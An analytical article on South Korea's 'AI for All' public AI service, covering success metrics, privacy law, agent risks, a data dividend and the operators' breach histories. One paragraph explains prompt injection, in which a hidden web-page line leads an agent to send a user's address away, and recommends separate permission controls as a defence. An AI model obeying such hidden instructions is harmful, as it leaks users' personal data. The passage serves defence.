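The science ministry has made the number of users its main measure of success. 이 reports that the idea came from people in the industry, who said that a new service effectively succeeds or fails within a week of its launch. Lee Jong-geun of the ministry said it prefers user numbers to benchmarks because people won't use a service that performs badly. User numbers will also affect each operator's share of GPUs, and an operator with low numbers could eventually lose its place.

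A user target is harder to game than a benchmark, because developers can tune a model to a test but can't easily make millions of people return to a service they dislike. Usage also matters in itself, since a public project that hardly anybody used would have failed, however good its models were.

A monthly user count doesn't show how often people use a service. Two services could each have 5 million monthly users, while on an average day 250,000 people use one and 1.25 million use the other. The second has five times as many daily users and is probably much more useful. The government plans to look at activity in March, which should reveal such differences.

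Even daily activity is a weak measure of whether the service helped, since people also come back after failed attempts. Counting completed tasks, as SK Telecom's executives prefer, would be a better test of the agents but harder to apply to the chatbot, because a conversation about history has no exact point of completion.

User numbers also don't measure whether the project achieves its aim of equal access. People who already use AI are the easiest to attract. A student who switches from ChatGPT counts as much as an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot, and is far cheaper to reach. An operator that cared only about its total would advertise to students and postpone the lessons for older people. If the ministry relied on app statistics, it could also miss people who call SK Telecom's phone line.

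The ministry could fix much of this without giving up its main measure. At the March check, it could ask a sample of each service's users whether they had used a chatbot before, how old they were and whether they had managed to do what they wanted. If it gave extra GPUs to a service that reached many first-time users, the operators would have a reason to look for such users.

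## User data, security and responsibility for errors

Each operator stores and manages its own users' data and is responsible if the data leaks. Lee Jong-geun of the science ministry stated this rule at the July briefing, according to 안's record of the question and answer. An operator may use the data to improve its service if the user consents or if it first removes identifying details. Lee added that, because this is a government project, the government would look closely at how the companies use and manage the data.

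The rule is less clear about an agent's mistakes than about leaks. Lee was asked about both, but answered about keeping and managing data. That answer may not cover someone who loses a housing benefit because the AI filled in the wrong income, since no data has leaked. The agreements between the government and the operators may cover such cases, but neither side appears to have published them.

### What the law adds

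Under the Personal Information Protection Act, people can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and stop the organisation from processing it. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the act. In July, PIPC (2026) published guidelines on how public institutions should apply it to AI, with stronger safeguards for riskier uses:

| Use of AI | Main safeguards |
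|---|---|
| Simple help, such as a chatbot or summaries | Rules on permitted uses, and filters on what goes in and comes out |
| Combining databases to analyse or recommend | A legal basis for using each outside database, limits on what the AI infers about people, and access controls |
| Selecting people, for example to receive a benefit | Checks for bias and accuracy, and ways for people to object, get an explanation and ask for a review |

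The guidelines are for public institutions, so they apply to the offices that the operators connect to, not directly to SK Telecom, KT or Kakao. If an office uses AI to reject an application, the applicant can ask the office to explain the decision. But if an operator's AI wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and there will be no official decision to challenge.

The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies and puts extra duties on those that provide "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. According to the guideline *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, these providers must manage risks, protect users, keep the AI under human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. They must also explain the AI's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible.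 A chatbot that drafts letters is unlikely to count as high-impact, but SK Telecom's planned explanations of health records might.

A change to the privacy law on 9 March 2027 could matter more to ordinary users, because it will let companies develop AI with personal data without anonymising it or replacing names and similar details with codes (pseudonymisation). A draft decree of 23 November would require companies to name a responsible person and delete the data once they no longer need it, 박 reported. The draft also sets out how the commission would review and approve each use. Developers of riskier technology would have to assess the dangers first and strictly control access, 박 reported the next day.

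In July, the commission said this exception was for AI with a public-interest or social purpose, as 방 of ZDNet Korea reported. A free national service could plausibly fit that description. If so, an operator would have a third way to use conversations, besides the two that Lee Jong-geun named. The operator might then be able to use a user's conversations after March even if the user had refused consent in December. The ministry could prevent this by holding the operators to the July rule, but it does not seem to have said whether it will.

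### The data in a hospital booking

Suppose a parent calls SK Telecom's service at night and asks for a clinic that can see a child with a fever. SK Telecom has not published which data its partners Goodoc (hospital search) and Tmap (directions) would receive, so the details in the table are inferences from what the task requires.

| Step | Data involved | Who receives it | Possible use in training |
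|---|---|---|---|
| The parent describes the problem | Voice, phone number, the child's age and symptoms | SK Telecom | Recognising speech and understanding requests |
| The service looks for a clinic | Area, type of clinic, time | Goodoc | Better search results |
| The AI calls the clinic to book | Names, phone number, reason for the visit, the receptionist's voice | SK Telecom and the clinic | Handling calls |
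| The parent asks for directions | Starting point and destination | Tmap | Predicting journeys |
| The service records the result | The conversation, the booking and anything saved to memory | SK Telecom | Completing similar tasks |

Goodoc doesn't need the child's name or the whole conversation to find a clinic. Sending everything would give another company a health record it had no use for. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy commission, said on 7 December that an agent should access only the minimum information needed to carry out the user's instruction, 안 reported. Song warned that taking more could amount to collecting data beyond the user's consent.

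Even the minimum data a service needs can reveal sensitive information about a user. Tmap needs the traveller's destination, which may be a cancer clinic or a psychiatric hospital. The call also involves someone who never signed up for the service. A parent who consents on behalf of a young child cannot also consent for the receptionist, whose voice SK Telecom might want to use for training.

Removing names from conversations doesn't always make them anonymous. A conversation about a man in his thirties who needs dialysis three times a week in a small town could identify him to anyone who lives there. The operator could also remove the town and his age, but the conversation would then be less useful for training the AI to find nearby treatment.

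An operator can erase a conversation from its database fairly easily, but if it has already trained a model on the conversation, removing the effect may require retraining the model. Users should therefore be able to opt out of training before they start using the service, without losing free access. The operators do not appear to have said whether they will allow this.

### What can go wrong when an agent acts

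The operators have announced some safeguards for agents, though most of them are still general promises.

| Risk | Announced safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sends a wrong application | SK Telecom promises that the user will give final approval | People may approve a long form without reading it |
| The AI makes a payment the user didn't want | SK Telecom was examining payment risks in October, and KT plans to add payments in stages | There is no announced spending limit or refund rule |
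| The AI calls someone from the user's number | SK Telecom's AI will identify itself as the user's agent | The person who answers can't easily check this |
| An outside agent takes personal data | Kakao is preparing checks on outside agents | An agent can change after it passes |

The calls also create a risk for people who don't use the service. Once families are used to an AI calling from a relative's number, a fraudster can fake the number and pretend to be the AI. SK Telecom could reduce this risk by barring its AI from asking the people it calls for money or passwords, and by telling the public about the ban.

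Kakao's checks on marketplace agents, which 김 reported in October, should catch careless work and obvious abuse. But an outside agent usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change what it does after Kakao approves it. Kakao would need to repeat the checks and, above all, limit the data it sends to each agent, so that a weather agent, for example, never receives a phone number it could leak.

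Even an AI agent that behaves honestly can leak user data. A language model receives instructions and ordinary information as the same kind of text, so it may follow a hidden line on a web page that tells it to send the user's address somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Better training makes these attacks succeed less often, but a separate program that controls permissions is a stronger defence. That program can block any transfer of the address that the user hasn't approved, even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

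Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, a science and technology university, surveyed 15 organisations in Korea and abroad that develop or use AI agents. Kim found that they generally required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to permissions, Choi reported in September. Some had also moved decisions about access to personal data from the model to a separate system. These organisations mostly used agents for tasks such as writing software, searching company documents and customer support, so their practices may not carry over perfectly to a nationwide service.

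Asked where the rules were unclear, the organisations could choose more than one answer:

| Uncertain point | Organisations, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Each company's legal position and who is liable | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority can pass to the AI | 7 |
| The purposes for which they may use information the AI creates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversations and long-term memory | 6 |

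Liability is hard to assign because one task can involve several companies. Suppose Toktok Baksa uses a partner's tax agent, which runs on a model from LG, and the user claims a deduction they aren't entitled to. The model may have misread a number, the partner may have used last year's rules, or Kakao may have passed on the wrong document. The user can't be expected to find out which. It would be fairest for Kakao to fix the problem for the user first and then recover the cost from whichever company caused the mistake. The July rule moves toward this approach for data, and the government could extend it to everything an agent does.

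Settling such disputes requires knowing what the AI did. In November, 이 reported calls for users to be able to check what authority they had given an AI assistant and which of their administrative records it had used. The operator could also use a log of this kind to show that a user had approved the form they were complaining about.

The government has also tested the services, but the ministry does not appear to have published any findings from the closed beta or from the private inspection planned for 16 October, which was to cover the beta services and how the operators would run them. On 26 November, 19 days before the launch, 최 and 윤 reported that NIPA was still discussing privacy protection and AI safeguards with the three consortia. That is late to be designing safeguards, though it is less worrying if the first version is mostly a chatbot.

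The privacy commission's guide to AI agents is also late. Song said it would come out in December and explain as clearly as possible how existing law applies, but that some questions would need new rules. If an operator has to change its service because of the guide, people will probably already be using the service.

### The data dividend

On 1 December, President Lee suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for sharing their usage records. 박 reported that the reward would grow the more they used the service.

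Minister Bae made a similar proposal in July, 박 reported at the time. It would recognise what people and their AI agents contribute and return the value as points or credits for AI services. Credits would be cheap for the government but of little use to someone whose chatbot is already free and unlimited. They would make more sense for the specialised agents that operators can charge for.

최 reported that if the service charged a fee, as Lee would prefer, the government was expected to discuss returning at least that amount in local currency, a kind of voucher that people spend in their own area. A user who paid 5,000 won and got 5,000 won back would lose nothing, but they would need to have the money first and understand the refund. That is easy enough for most people but harder for the older and poorer users the project is supposed to reach. A dividend on top of a free service would avoid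 this problem.

Paying 10 million people 1,000 won a month would cost 120 billion won a year, nearly half of the 250 billion won proposed for the whole project in 2027. Even then, 1,000 won seems too little to change anyone's habits.

Paying by use could also encourage people to earn more by asking pointless questions, or by having a program ask them. The government would then pay for both the dividend and the GPUs, and the resulting records would be poor training material. A flat payment for agreeing to share would be harder to abuse.

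Protecting privacy while paying users for their records needs just as much work. An operator has to know who shared which records in order to pay them, but removing identities is supposed to break that link. The operator could store the payment list separately from the conversations, but someone would have to design and check that system. It is also unclear whether poor users, who need the money more than rich ones, would be consenting freely. Nobody appears to have settled how much users would be paid, for which records, or by whom.

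### Whether running the service in Korea protects the data

President Lee and an industry source quoted by 최 and 윤 both counted data sovereignty and security among the advantages of AI for All over global services. The evidence for the data sovereignty advantage is much better than the evidence for the security advantage.

If an operator keeps its data and models in Korea, Korean regulators can demand records, inspect the computers and fine the company, and a foreign owner can't suddenly change the terms. This control depends on the operator not sending users' words to a foreign model through an API. But hackers can attack a server in Seoul from anywhere, and all three lead companies have had serious security problems.

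The largest breach was at SK Telecom, where hackers stole SIM card data belonging to some 23 million subscribers. In August 2025, South Korea's privacy commission fined the company about 134.8 billion won. The commission found weak access controls and unencrypted authentication keys, and said the company had been late to inform customers. SK Telecom said it felt a heavy responsibility but regretted that the decision did not reflect its explanations.

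Kakao's case concerned open chat, the part of KakaoTalk where strangers can talk without giving their real names. In May 2024, the commission fined Kakao about 15.1 billion won because attackers had identified some of the users. Kakao disputed the finding, arguing that the identification numbers involved were not in themselves personal information. This matters for AI for All because an operator that takes a narrow view of personal information may also think it has anonymized data when it hasn't.

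안 reported on 7 December that police had recently concluded that false reporting and the disposal of servers at KT after a break-in were deliberate, and had sent the case of KT's former head of information security and others to prosecutors. Song said the commission would consider further penalties once the outcome was confirmed. LG Uplus, which will help run the models in Kakao's consortium, disposed of servers before an investigation of its own case began. The commission is waiting for the police in that case too and has not yet established a violation.

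These last two cases weaken the argument from control more than the hacking does. Being able to inspect a Korean company's servers is a big advantage over dealing with a foreign company, but only if the servers still exist at the time of the inspection.

A foreign chatbot would not necessarily be safer, because no large company can promise that it will never have a breach. But the operators' records give users no reason to assume that their data is safe because it is in Korea. Nationally, the commission received more than twice as many reports of leaks in the first ten months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Song blamed years of underinvestment, citing forgotten test servers, unused APIs, poor supervision of contractors and too few specialist staff. AI for All will add many new APIs and partners to companies that may not yet have fixed these problems.

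Government supervision may also shrink later. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy adviser, said in July that the state would bear the early risks and withdraw once the market could support itself, according to 최. Lee Jong-geun based his promise to monitor how operators use data on AI for All being a government project. If the state withdrew, users would depend mainly on the privacy commission.

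The commission is getting more investigators in early 2027. It also has a budget to reward people who report that a company has hidden a leak or destroyed evidence, though it still needs a legal basis for the payments. The rewards could be especially useful at companies like these, because employees may be the only people who know that a server has gone missing.
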